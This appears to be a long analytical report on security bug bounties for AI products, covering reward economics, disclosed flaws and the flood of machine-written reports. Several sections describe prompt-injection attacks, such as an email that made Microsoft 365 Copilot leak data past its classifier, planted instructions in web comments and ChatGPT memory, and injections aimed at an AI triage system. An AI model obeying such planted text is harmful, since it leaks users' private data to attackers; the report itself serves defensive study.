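Suppose she can find an ordinary flaw on other companies' sites every 20 hours, 30% of these turn out to be duplicates, and each of the others earns $800, the median bounty Sridhar and Ng cite. She then averages $28 an hour. She could instead spend 100 hours looking for a serious flaw at OpenAI, with a 20% chance of finding one and an 80% chance that a flaw she finds is new. These hours and probabilities are invented, but the OpenAI rewards are the ones described above. The last column shows how likely she would have to be to find the flaw for the search to average $28 an hour too.

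| Target | Reward | Expected income per hour | Chance needed to match $28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT account takeover, old scale | $6,500 | $10 | 54% |
| The same, new scale without bonuses | $30,000 | $48 | 12% |
| The same, with all three bonuses | $51,577 | $83 | 7% |
| Hijacked agent, Safety bounty maximum | $7,500 | $12 | 47% |

The new scale lowers the chance of success she needs to make testing ChatGPT worthwhile from more than one in two to about one in eight. A change like this could explain why Google's experienced researchers moved to Tier 0 when the rewards went up. It also suggests that OpenAI will struggle to attract the same people to its Safety bounty, unless hijacking an agent is much easier than taking over an account.

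An average of $48 an hour can still be a bad living because, with these numbers, she has an 84% chance of earning nothing from any one search. After five searches, or 500 hours, she still has a 42% chance of having earned nothing. A student or someone with a salary can take that risk more easily than someone who pays rent from bounties. Sridhar and Ng describe one remedy, Google's practice of paying established researchers a retainer for taking part regularly, with bonuses for what they find. Jack Cable, a leading researcher on HackerOne, said the arrangement appealed to him.

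## What researchers have found in deployed AI products

Outsiders have found ways to read strangers' conversations with ChatGPT and Meta AI, to steal company data through Microsoft's workplace assistant, and to run their own code on programmers' computers. Some earned a bounty, and others work for security firms that study popular products and publish the results. Companies had usually fixed the flaw before the details came out.

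### Ordinary web and account flaws

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by sending someone a link. In October 2026 the security firm Parameter Labs reported that an attacker could use such a link to get into the account of whoever opened it.

The problem came from how ChatGPT handled two things a conversation can include, working previews of web pages and interactive graphs. The code in a preview could do anything, so ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, an isolated frame that cannot access the user's account. To display a graph, ChatGPT's main page loaded an outside component called MathLive, which includes an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas. According to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*, the keyboard accepted messages without checking where they came from.

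Code in the sandbox could therefore use the keyboard to reach the main page, where the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT. It could list the victim's conversations, open ones the victim had never shared, send their contents to another server, and act in the victim's name. In Parameter's first version of the attack, the victim had to press the preview button, but in a later one, opening the link was enough.

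Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) describes a ChatGPT flaw that allowed access to private conversations. Parameter reported it through OpenAI's bounty programme on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced the flaw and raised its priority from P2 to P1, the highest level, on 21 October. The website blocked the attack from 26 October, and Parameter published its report two days later. Parameter's researchers had tested only on accounts they controlled.

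OpenAI's repair protected ChatGPT, but other websites can use MathLive too. On 31 October, three days after Parameter's report became public, MathLive's developers changed the keyboard so that it accepts messages only from its own site, unless a website's developers allow others. When a flaw involves a shared component, the finder ideally agrees when to publish with both the component's maker and the company that pays the bounty.

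Parameter received $5,000, which Willison thought might be low for a flaw with such a wide reach, according to Infobae. The flaw could fairly be described as a one-click account takeover, for which OpenAI used to pay $6,500. Parameter may get more, because its bounty is recent enough for the top-up that came with OpenAI's new pay scale.

Three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, broke into OpenAI staff accounts in the summer of 2026. They first took control of the server for the company's community forum, which runs on outside software called Discourse, through a flaw in how the forum processed uploaded images. They then got into the staff accounts through a second flaw, in the system that lets one login work across several OpenAI services.

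Reports differ slightly on how far the researchers got. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, follows the Wall Street Journal's report that they reached one employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) refers to several employees' accounts. The researchers proposed a change to the private code to prove they had access, and did not explore sensitive information.

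OpenAI fixed the vulnerability within 14 hours and paid $6,500. The payment covered only the login flaw, because the forum software was outside the bounty's scope. Hacktron had spent about $3,000 on the AI model it used in the attack, according to Digital Trends' *Experts used AI to break into OpenAI*, which left roughly $3,500 for the team's time. Hacktron's Fabian Faessler claims that OpenAI's head of information security called the team unprofessional and later apologised.

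OpenAI can reasonably leave Discourse out of its bounty, since it did not write the software. But attackers have no reason to respect the scope, and in this case Discourse was the way in. A July 2024 copy of OpenAI's bounty rules told researchers to test only systems in scope. A researcher who followed that rule strictly would have left the forum alone and might never have learnt what the two flaws could do together.

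Hacktron (2026) had earlier found a critical flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. It also began with a weakness on an OpenAI forum site, which the team found after "a few days of painful digging".

Another flaw in this group is just as familiar from older software. A researcher named Krut got ChatGPT to send requests to an internal address in its cloud system that outsiders should not be able to reach. According to SecurityWeek, this could have given Krut access to the Azure cloud infrastructure OpenAI uses. Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bounty programme, and OpenAI rated it high severity and patched it quickly.

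Meta paid Sandeep Hodkasia $10,000 for a bug that let anyone read other people's private prompts to the Meta AI chatbot, and the chatbot's answers. The security company Malwarebytes covered his discovery in *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025). A month earlier, it had described another way to read strangers' chats. The app's Discover feed displayed conversations that people had "shared", often without realising that others could see them. Meta insisted that the feed was not a bug.

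Bug bounties generally reward people for showing that a product does something its maker did not intend. They are poorly suited to a product that works as designed but surprises its users, although the two problems may look much the same to an embarrassed user.

### A leak or an invention?

Unlike Twitter's account lookup, a chatbot can make things up, so when it prints what looks like a stranger's medical letter, it can be hard to tell whether it has leaked a real one.

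Adam Uzonyi reported that ChatGPT had exposed other users' personal and health information. The Bugcrowd page in *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) lists the report as priority P1, with a $2,000 reward and the status "Resolved". Uzonyi says this happened only after the reports were reopened, and he describes the case as a failure of triage. He calls the underlying difficulty the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem".

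Someone who finds an apparent leak of private data can do little to confirm that it is real. Suppose a homework assistant shows a pupil an essay with another child's name and school on it. Even if the name and school are real, the model may have made up the essay. Contacting the child would spread the private information further if the leak were genuine. The company that makes the assistant can search its records for the essay, so it is the only practical judge of a report about its own product.

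A researcher who publishes as requilence (2025) emailed OpenAI about a concern over the privacy of ChatGPT conversations, avoiding its bug bounty programme because of the confidentiality terms. OpenAI had replied by 16 July 2025. The researcher urged companies to staff their security inboxes with people who can answer within three to five business days.

### Assistants that obeyed planted text

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's own work. If an employee asks about next year's budget, Copilot searches the employee's mail and files and passes the relevant material to a model with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the answers more useful, but it also means the model may read a stranger's email alongside confidential documents.

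Researchers at Aim Labs found that one email could make Copilot leak data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the model could follow instructions in it and send out other material from its context. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the recipient did not have to click on anything.

To prevent this sort of theft, Microsoft had used a classifier to look for planted instructions and had removed links that might carry data to an outsider. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the email evaded both safeguards. Each could work most of the time and still fail against an email written specifically to evade it.

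Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and gave it the public identifier CVE-2025-32711. It fixed the flaw on its own side, so customers did not have to do anything, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains. Microsoft said attackers had not reached user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

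Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. He blames a combination of three conditions: the system can read private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out.

Removing any one of these would prevent the theft, but customers want all three. An assistant that cannot read private mail, or mail from strangers, would not be much help with an inbox. Companies therefore often try to control the routes by which data can leave. This can work well for known routes, but it doesn't stop the model from following a stranger's instructions, so data can still be stolen through another unguarded route.

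When ChatGPT uses an outside service, it normally shows the user where the data will go and asks for approval. In *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel*, Check Point Research reports that information could leave without that approval through a hidden connection from the part of ChatGPT that runs code. OpenAI closed the connection on 20 February 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*.

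An attack may also combine several weaknesses that would do little harm separately. *HackedGPT*, from the security firm Tenable, covers seven flaws and techniques that its researchers found in ChatGPT. Some got the model to read planted text, for example in the comments on a web page that the user had asked it to summarise. Others hid the text from the user or disguised a dangerous link. One left instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they could affect later conversations.

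Tenable published its findings before OpenAI had fixed all seven flaws. By November 2025 OpenAI had fixed some, but "several" still worked with GPT-5, according to TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws*. Tenable did not specify which, so users who learnt they were at risk did not know which habits to change.

Anthropic's products have had similar problems. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* (2025) also lists three flaws in Claude's connectors for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes that let attackers run commands. Another technique extracted data through the service Claude uses for files.

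### Coding tools that ran an attacker's code

A coding agent reads a project, edits its files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. An attacker who gains control of the agent may be able to do whatever the programmer can.

A contestant at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, found a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that let an attacker run any code with the user's permissions. Codex did not properly check some of the settings it took from configuration files before using them. The attack required the user to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page. On a programmer's computer, the attacker could then copy passwords or tamper with a program before its release. OpenAI issued an update to correct the flaw, according to Zero Day Initiative's advisory of 10 September, *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026).

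The victim had to open a file, but that is not the same as agreeing to run what is in it. Permission checks exist largely to keep the two decisions separate.

OpenAI could fix the flaw in ChatGPT's shared links for everyone at once by changing its website, but an update to software on people's own computers protects only those who install it. Publishing the flaw puts everyone else at greater risk, because attackers then know where to look.

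Phantom Labs, the research team of the security firm BeyondTrust, found another flaw in Codex that let an attacker insert commands and steal access tokens, the digital keys that let software act for their owner, for the code-hosting site GitHub. According to a social media post by hasamba in *AI Security*, BeyondTrust told OpenAI about the flaw on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI issued an urgent fix on 23 December, with more work to follow. TechRadar dates a fix for the same type of Codex flaw to the week of 20 February 2026. If both sources describe the same flaw, the February fix may have been the last of the later repairs.

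According to Hacktron, Google's coding tool, Antigravity, had a flaw that could let an attacker take over a user's system when the user opened a malicious website.

Anthropic is already working to fix Claude Code's permission prompt, but a prompt like this stops an attack only if the tool recognises every command that needs approval. People can write the same command in many ways, so a fix that catches one version may miss another.

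A broader fix might limit what a command can do once it runs, so that a missed permission prompt causes less damage. In the bounty rules, Anthropic promises a "more holistic fix" but does not specify its method. Until that fix is released, Claude Code users have reason to be careful about which projects they open, whether or not a permission prompt appears.

### How seven repairs compare

The table lists repaired flaws from all three groups. The channel "Company" means the finder reported the flaw to the company, either through a bounty or directly. A dash marks a missing detail.

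| Product | Finder | Channel | Reported | Fixed | Effect | Severity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Sandeep Hodkasia | Bounty | – | By July 2025 | Anyone could read private prompts and answers | – | $10,000 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Company | January 2025 | May 2025 | An email could extract company data | Critical | – |
| Codex | BeyondTrust | Company | 16 December 2025 | 23 December 2025, then further fixes | Theft of GitHub tokens | Critical | – |
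| ChatGPT | Check Point Research | Company | – | 20 February 2026 | Conversation data could leave without approval | – | – |
| OpenAI's forum and login system | Hacktron | Bounty | Summer 2026 | Within 14 hours | Access to a staff account and private code | – | $6,500 |
| Codex | Pwn2Own contestant | Contest | – | By 10 September 2026 | An attacker could run code on the user's computer | – | – |
| ChatGPT | Parameter Labs | Bounty | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | A link could expose private chats and the account | P1 | $5,000 |

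OpenAI took between 14 hours and eight days to make its first repair in the three cases with known intervals, while Microsoft took about four months for EchoLeak. This does not show that OpenAI is generally faster, because the faults differed. A missing check on who sent a message is narrow and has an obvious remedy. EchoLeak got past several safeguards, and Microsoft may have had to rework more than one.

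OpenAI's repairs were also much faster than the 52-day median that Sridhar and Ng found for resolving reports on HackerOne. But that figure covers valid reports of every kind, including minor ones. The flaws OpenAI fixed were serious, and the security firms that found them would probably want to publicise them, which would give any company reason to hurry.

Severity did not reliably predict payment in these cases. OpenAI gave its top priority level to reports from both Parameter and Uzonyi, but one earned two and a half times as much as the other.

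### Did the bounties find these flaws?

Three of the seven reports in the table went to bounty programmes, but the programmes did not necessarily prompt the discoveries. Hacktron and Parameter are security firms and might well have done the research for the publicity alone. A firm that would have done the work anyway can still report its findings to a bounty programme and collect some money.

Even then the bounty can be valuable, because it gives the firm clear rules for testing and gets its report to staff who know what to do with it. But to work out how many flaws were reported only because of its bounty, a company would have to subtract those that people would have found and reported anyway, and it can't get that number from a list of paid reports. It could make a rough estimate by asking finders why they looked, though people who hope to be paid again may not answer candidly.

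The companies also find flaws themselves. OpenAI once asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to look for and fix weaknesses, according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. In November 2026 it brought in researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems to search alongside its own. Help Net Security describes another effort, Defense Factory, in which OpenAI's engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and test repairs.

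These reports describe how hard OpenAI is looking for flaws, but not how many it has found. Its CVE policy does not provide that number, because it covers only flaws discovered outside the company's standard internal security processes (OpenAI, 2025). Flaws that OpenAI's own engineers find and fix may therefore never appear in the public record, so readers of published findings will tend to overestimate the share that outsiders found.

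### What programme totals show

OpenAI's totals of 209 and later 409 rewarded reports are among the few such figures for an AI company's security bounty. They give a rough idea of how many useful reports the company gets. They do not include the number of reports received, so nobody can work out what share was valid. That share matters because a programme that rewards 200 of 10,000 reports has far more to review than one that rewards 200 of 400.

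The totals also reveal little about cost. OpenAI's rewards ranged from $200 to $20,000 when the programme began. If every reward stayed within that range, the first 209 cost between $41,800 and $4.18 million in total, though neither extreme is likely.

Anthropic has published detailed results from its jailbreak tests, but the rules for its public security bounty do not commit the company to publishing any statistics. Totals for ordinary security flaws should be easier to publish safely, since knowing how many broken login pages a company has repaired would not help an attacker.

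The most useful figures would be the numbers of reports received, valid reports and duplicates, along with the total paid and the median time to repair. They would be even more useful if the company separated severe flaws from minor ones, because otherwise it could lower its median repair time by fixing a hundred trivial bugs quickly while one dangerous flaw stayed open all year.

### Why more reports need not mean worse products

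PostgreSQL, a widely used database, usually has a new release in September. Willison notes that the 2026 release came two months late, mainly because its developers had to deal with a large number of issues that people had found with AI. AI had given people a faster way to find issues in it, and there is little reason to think the database had suddenly become much less secure.

The same caution applies to the rise in OpenAI's rewarded reports after March 2025. Besides raising its maximum reward that month, OpenAI ran a promotion until the end of April that paid $400 to $13,000 for access control flaws, according to eWeek. If reports about access control jumped that April, the promotion would be a more likely reason than a decline in the quality of OpenAI's code.

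A better measure would be the number of flaws found per hour of research. Suppose researchers spend 1,000 hours on the homework assistant in one year and find 20 flaws, then spend 4,000 hours the next year and find 50. Reports have risen by 150%, but flaws found per 1,000 hours have fallen from 20 to 12.5.

That fall could mean that the assistant is safer than it was, because researchers found the easy flaws in the first year and left only hard ones. It could also mean that the extra hours came from beginners, who find less in the same time whatever the state of the product. To tell which, the company would need to know who was searching and, ideally, compare the same people across both years. Few researchers record their hours, and those who find nothing rarely report it.

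A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The product may have improved, or researchers may have moved to a programme that pays better.

### What the published cases leave out

The public learns of a flaw only if someone finds it and someone publishes it. Companies differ in how often each happens, so the safer of two products can look worse. The figures below are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
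|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the product | 40 | 100 |
| Flaws that researchers find | 20 | 20 |
| Share of those that become public | 80% | 30% |
| Published flaws | 16 | 6 |
| Flaws nobody has found | 20 | 80 |

A customer who counted published flaws would choose Company B, which has four times as many undiscovered ones.

Company policies affect how flaws are recorded. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE although customers had nothing to install. OpenAI generally does not assign one to a flaw on its own servers, so a search of the CVE list would probably turn up the Codex flaw from Pwn2Own but not the leak of private ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic will probably close reports of attacks on Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates, so dozens of working attacks could be recorded as a single repair.

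Public reports also overrepresent severe flaws and flaws that were fixed, because firms prefer to write about dramatic discoveries and finders usually wait for a repair before they publish. Hijacks that work only occasionally may be missing too, because OpenAI's Safety bounty normally requires a hijack to succeed at least half the time.

Some claims that nobody exploited a flaw are also more reliable than others. Parameter saw no evidence that anyone had used the flaw it found against real users, but an outside firm cannot inspect OpenAI's logs. Microsoft was better placed to check when it said that attackers had not used EchoLeak to access data. Even a company can miss abuse of its own systems, though. Twitter saw no sign of it, and months later someone offered its users' details for sale.

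Duplicates offer one way to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose the maker of the homework assistant has its own engineers search the product while outsiders do the same, and neither group knows what the other has found. The outsiders find 40 flaws and the engineers find 30, with 12 in common. The outsiders have therefore found 12 of the engineers' 30, or 40%. If they have found 40% of all the flaws too, their 40 imply a total of about 100. The general formula is

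total ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each group found and m is the number they have in common. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Here the two groups have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain.

The estimate will be too low if both groups find the same easy flaws. Suppose 30 of the 100 flaws are easy and 70 are hard, and each group finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each group would find 31 flaws, with about 20 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 48. A company should therefore treat the result as a minimum, unless the groups search such different parts of the product that they rarely find the same flaws.

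Outsiders cannot make this calculation because they see neither the duplicates nor the engineers' list. A company that keeps both could publish an estimate for each product without describing any flaws.

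## Machine-written reports and the return of restricted access

Language models help people find real flaws, but they also let anyone write a convincing false report in minutes, and somebody has to check each one. During 2026, the operators of several well-known bounties cut rewards, limited who could report or stopped taking reports, and most blamed the volume of reports. These bounties cover software in general, not AI models, but AI companies' security bounties run on the same platforms and attract many of the same people. Anthropic opened its security bounty to the public during the surge in reports.

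### What a false report costs

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, and a triager needs half an hour to dismiss each false one. The 950 false reports take 475 hours, so each valid report costs 9.5 hours of wasted triage. If the number of false reports triples and nothing else changes, the cost rises to 28.5 hours. The general formula is

t × (1 − v) / v

where t is the time needed to dismiss a false report and v is the share of reports that are valid.

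Half an hour is a fair guess for t. Senior engineers at the software company Elastic spend 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*. At curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, three or four people each spend between half an hour and three hours on every report. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that his team can dismiss the worst reports in minutes. Long, well-written false reports do more harm because they take longer to dismiss.

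Language models have cut the cost of writing a report far more than the cost of triaging one. If someone spends five hours on a report and values her time at $20 an hour, a $2,000 reward justifies the effort only if she has at least a 5% chance of being right. If a model writes the report for $1, a one in 2,000 chance is enough. If only one in 2,000 reports were valid, a programme that spent half an hour triaging each would spend about 1,000 hours for every valid one.

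Valid reports have increased too. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that submissions to bounty platforms have grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9 times. She cannot say how much of either increase comes from AI, because many good reports involve both a person and a model. With the same growth, the programme in the example would get 2,800 reports, 95 of them valid. Staff would spend about 1,350 hours dismissing invalid reports, up from 475, which is about 14 hours for each valid report.

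Duplicate reports add work even when they are correct. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, from November 2026, says that the company now gets 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023 and that the average report is three times as long.

### Curl's two floods

Curl started paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. By the time it stopped, the bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000. In earlier years, over 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. If three people spent half an hour each on every report that didn't, the time spent on such reports for each real vulnerability rose from about 8.5 hours to at least 28.5. Some of that time was still useful, since some of the rejected reports described ordinary bugs that curl could fix.

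Stenberg tried milder remedies first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

Reports dropped sharply at first. Then, from about March, curl received a second flood of reports, this time good ones. In *The pressure*, Stenberg writes that more than one report was arriving each day, twice the rate of 2025, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". He was spending almost all his working days on them. In a later post, Stenberg (2026) counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far that year, nearly as many as during the entire bounty.

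People kept reporting real flaws in curl without being paid. This doesn't show that the money never mattered, because AI tools for finding flaws were improving at the same time. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025 already credited AI-powered tools with all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Two of the six new reports that week were plainly AI-generated rubbish. Curl is also famous, so finding a flaw in it is good for a researcher's reputation. An obscure product that stopped paying would probably lose more of its valid reports.

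A report can also identify a real bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. When an AI tool scanned curl and produced 45 findings, Stenberg (2026) and his colleagues confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The other four were not bugs. Stenberg thought the findings were good but that the tool far too readily labelled them as security problems.

Maintainers still have to deal with good reports. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its open issue tracker and keeps only high and critical ones private, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

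### Other programmes that cut back

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies support and that had paid curl's rewards, paused new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne, which runs the fund, said that AI was helping people find flaws faster and had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Better triage would not solve that problem, because valid reports alone can overwhelm a project.

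Submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounty, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of poor quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

GitHub kept its bounty open but split it in two. For reports sent on or after 27 July 2026, GitHub pays members of a permanent invited tier three to four times as much as everyone else:

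| Severity | Public tier | Invited tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for the invited tier with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. In the public tier, people without a good enough record on HackerOne can send up to four reports while they build up their record.

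Google went further and, on 1 October 2026, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and "the vast majority" were not valid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The pause does not affect reports about the software supply chain, such as those showing how an attacker could tamper with a project's code before release. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Google's AI bounty, which handles flaws in open-source projects closely tied to its AI products, also remains open.

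Intel has suspended its bug bounty programme, but the cause is unknown. In September 2026, Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* reported that the company's bounty page was marked "suspended" and that a new programme offered no rewards. Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* confirmed both points. People can still report flaws to Intel, but they won't be paid. Phoronix suspected that AI-written reports were behind the change. Intel gave no reason, and in October Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* noted that the company still had not confirmed the theory. Intel had started with invited researchers in 2017 and opened its bounty to everyone in 2018. The programme had been useful, accounting for 105 of the 231 CVEs Intel addressed in 2020.

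### Which good reports each remedy loses

Requiring a working proof of concept is the fairest filter, because it tests the report and not the person. A triager can often check one quickly, and someone reporting a flaw that a model hallucinated will struggle to supply one. But some people see real flaws that they can't demonstrate. A customer who briefly sees another customer's invoices may not know how to make it happen again. A researcher may be unable to prove a flaw without entering a stranger's account, which the rules forbid. Attacks that only rarely succeed in hijacking an AI agent would also fail this test.

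Programmes reject some reports even when the demonstration works perfectly. GitHub considers users responsible for content they choose to give an AI tool, so it generally does not count a prompt injection in that content as a flaw in its security. OpenAI's Safety bounty does cover this kind of attack.

**Reputation thresholds.** HackerOne gives researchers a score called Signal, based on the quality of their past reports. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received more than 30 reports in the month to mid-January 2026 and began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0. Newcomers could still send a few reports at first, but since 19 February they have had to contact the security team on Slack instead, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

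A threshold like this shuts out a first-time reporter with one excellent finding. The loss could be especially large for an AI company, since the biologists and academics who could help it may have no record of finding web flaws. GitHub's four trial reports are a sensible compromise. A careful newcomer whose reports are right half the time has a 94% chance of getting at least one accepted in four attempts, compared with 4% for someone who sends raw model output that is right once in 100 times.

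The limit has little effect if people can keep opening new accounts, which was one of Stenberg's complaints about reputation scores. According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), HackerOne has therefore required proof of identity for bounty submissions since the third quarter of 2026. People who refuse can still report to unpaid programmes.

**Lower public pay.** Cutting rewards does little to deter reports that cost almost nothing to write. In the earlier example, halving the $2,000 reward would raise the chance of success a $1 report needs to break even from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, and many people would still submit one. Someone who has to spend three weeks on a difficult flaw is much more likely to go elsewhere. Higher pay brought Google far more valuable reports on its most sensitive products, which suggests that a company should be most careful about cutting rewards for serious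 flaws.

Cuts to rewards for routine flaws are easier to defend. Sprague expects ordinary medium-severity bugs to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. A company can run many of the same tools on its own code before an outsider does.

Charging people to submit a report would deter low-effort reports more effectively. With a $20 deposit, refunded for valid reports, the same sender would need about a 1 in 100 chance of success to break even. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because international payments and refunds are a burden and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

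Like OpenAI's loyalty bonus, an invited tier offers little to a specialist the company has never heard of. GitHub's version is less restrictive than a fully private programme, since strangers can still report flaws and can qualify for the invited tier through their results. But, like a lower reward for flaws in new features, it gives researchers a reason to delay reporting. Someone who has found two critical flaws would get $20,000 for reporting both at once, but at least $40,000 if she reported one and held back the other until she was admitted to the invited tier.

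Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. It built a triage system in which Anthropic's model Claude reads each report that has passed HackerOne's automated check. The model assesses who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person would already have the same access legitimately. A second review is then completed before the first is taken into account. If a claim seems worth testing, the system tries it on a disposable virtual machine. This costs about $2 for a typical report. An Elastic engineer makes the final decision.

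In a test on 764 old reports, the system agreed with Elastic's staff 85% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret, because if 95% of a programme's reports were invalid, a system that rejected everything would agree with the staff 95% of the time and never find a flaw. The share of valid reports that the system rejects matters more, but Elastic does not give it. Elastic does say that during development the system was too sceptical about cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser.

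The sender can also attack the triage system, for example by putting a prompt injection in the report to make the model raise the severity or approve a bounty. Elastic considers this the most likely form of attack, so it does not let the model message researchers or take other outside actions itself.

HackerOne relies on machines more heavily. Its agents now process close to half of all reports, automatically closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates. Lee says they match or beat human accuracy on these simpler decisions, though that is HackerOne's own assessment of its product. If a researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. An experienced bounty hunter will probably know to comment, but a customer who reported a problem to be helpful may give up.

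Companies may not notice the valid reports they lose this way. Suppose machines close half of the 2,850 false reports in the example, along with five of the 50 valid ones. The human time wasted per valid report falls from 28.5 hours to about 16, which looks like a large improvement, but five real flaws remain open, unknown to the company. To estimate the loss, a company could have staff check a random sample of the reports its machines closed.

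### Anthropic's opposite move

Anthropic began paying the public for security flaws in May 2026, about three months after HackerOne's surge began and less than three months before GitHub created its invited tier. OpenAI raised its rewards that November. Neither change fits the pattern at curl, GitHub and Google.

Anthropic's main defence is the rule on scanner and AI output that it added to its unpaid programme in February. The rule requires a working proof of concept and lets Anthropic close false or theoretical reports as "Not Applicable", which lowers the sender's reputation on HackerOne. Researchers can still let a model find a flaw and write the report, as long as they have checked that the attack works. GitHub takes the same view.

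That is a better rule than a ban, which Anthropic could hardly enforce. Sprague says it is difficult to tell whether a person or a model wrote a report, and curl's attempt to make people declare their use of AI failed almost immediately. The rule works mainly through its demand for proof, since a false report would earn nothing whoever wrote it. The mention of AI is mainly a warning to people who might otherwise paste a model's answer into the form.

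Anthropic may also be less exposed than the programmes that retreated. Lee says the surge hit public programmes harder than private ones, and was worst where open-source code was in scope, because many people run the same AI scanners on the same code and submit the same findings. Outsiders cannot scan the code of a private web service, although Anthropic's scope includes some code repositories. Its rules also exclude many of the minor faults that automated scanners tend to report, such as missing security settings on cookies.

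The written rules set no minimum reputation and no limit on the number of reports a newcomer may send. But HackerOne applies its identity check to its bounties generally, and since October it has given companies more control over who can submit reports to a public programme and how many. Anthropic could therefore tighten access considerably and still call its bounty public.

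## Publication, confidentiality and legal protection

Anthropic and OpenAI accept reports of security flaws from anyone who meets their requirements, but each company decides when the finder may tell other people. A researcher who publishes too early can lose safe harbour protection.

### What researchers may publish

As in its old VDP, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws they report through its security bounty, but they must wait for its written confirmation. Until then, they may not even reveal that a flaw exists. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, though they also refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines.

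Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in March, Anthropic fixes it in April, and in May she asks whether she may write about it but gets no reply. Anthropic's rules require her to keep waiting, even though the flaw can no longer hurt anyone. She could announce that she will publish after 90 days regardless, as some researchers do in ordinary software security. But Anthropic denies safe harbour to reports that involve threats, and it would decide whether her announcement counted as a threat.

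Anthropic's jailbreak bounty is much stricter. Under its non-disclosure agreement, participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need express permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. They must also keep secret the test questions, how the filters work, details of the models and the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely, so it could describe a jailbreak in a research paper while the person who found it is still not allowed to disclose it.

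OpenAI's security and biology bounties also differ in their confidentiality rules. An older version of the security bounty rules required researchers to keep flaws confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving a report. For its biology bounty on GPT-5.5, OpenAI put all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers accepted into the ongoing programme that replaced it must also sign one, according to OpenAI's July announcement.

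| Programme | Who may report | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Anyone who meets the rules | After written confirmation, with no stated deadline |
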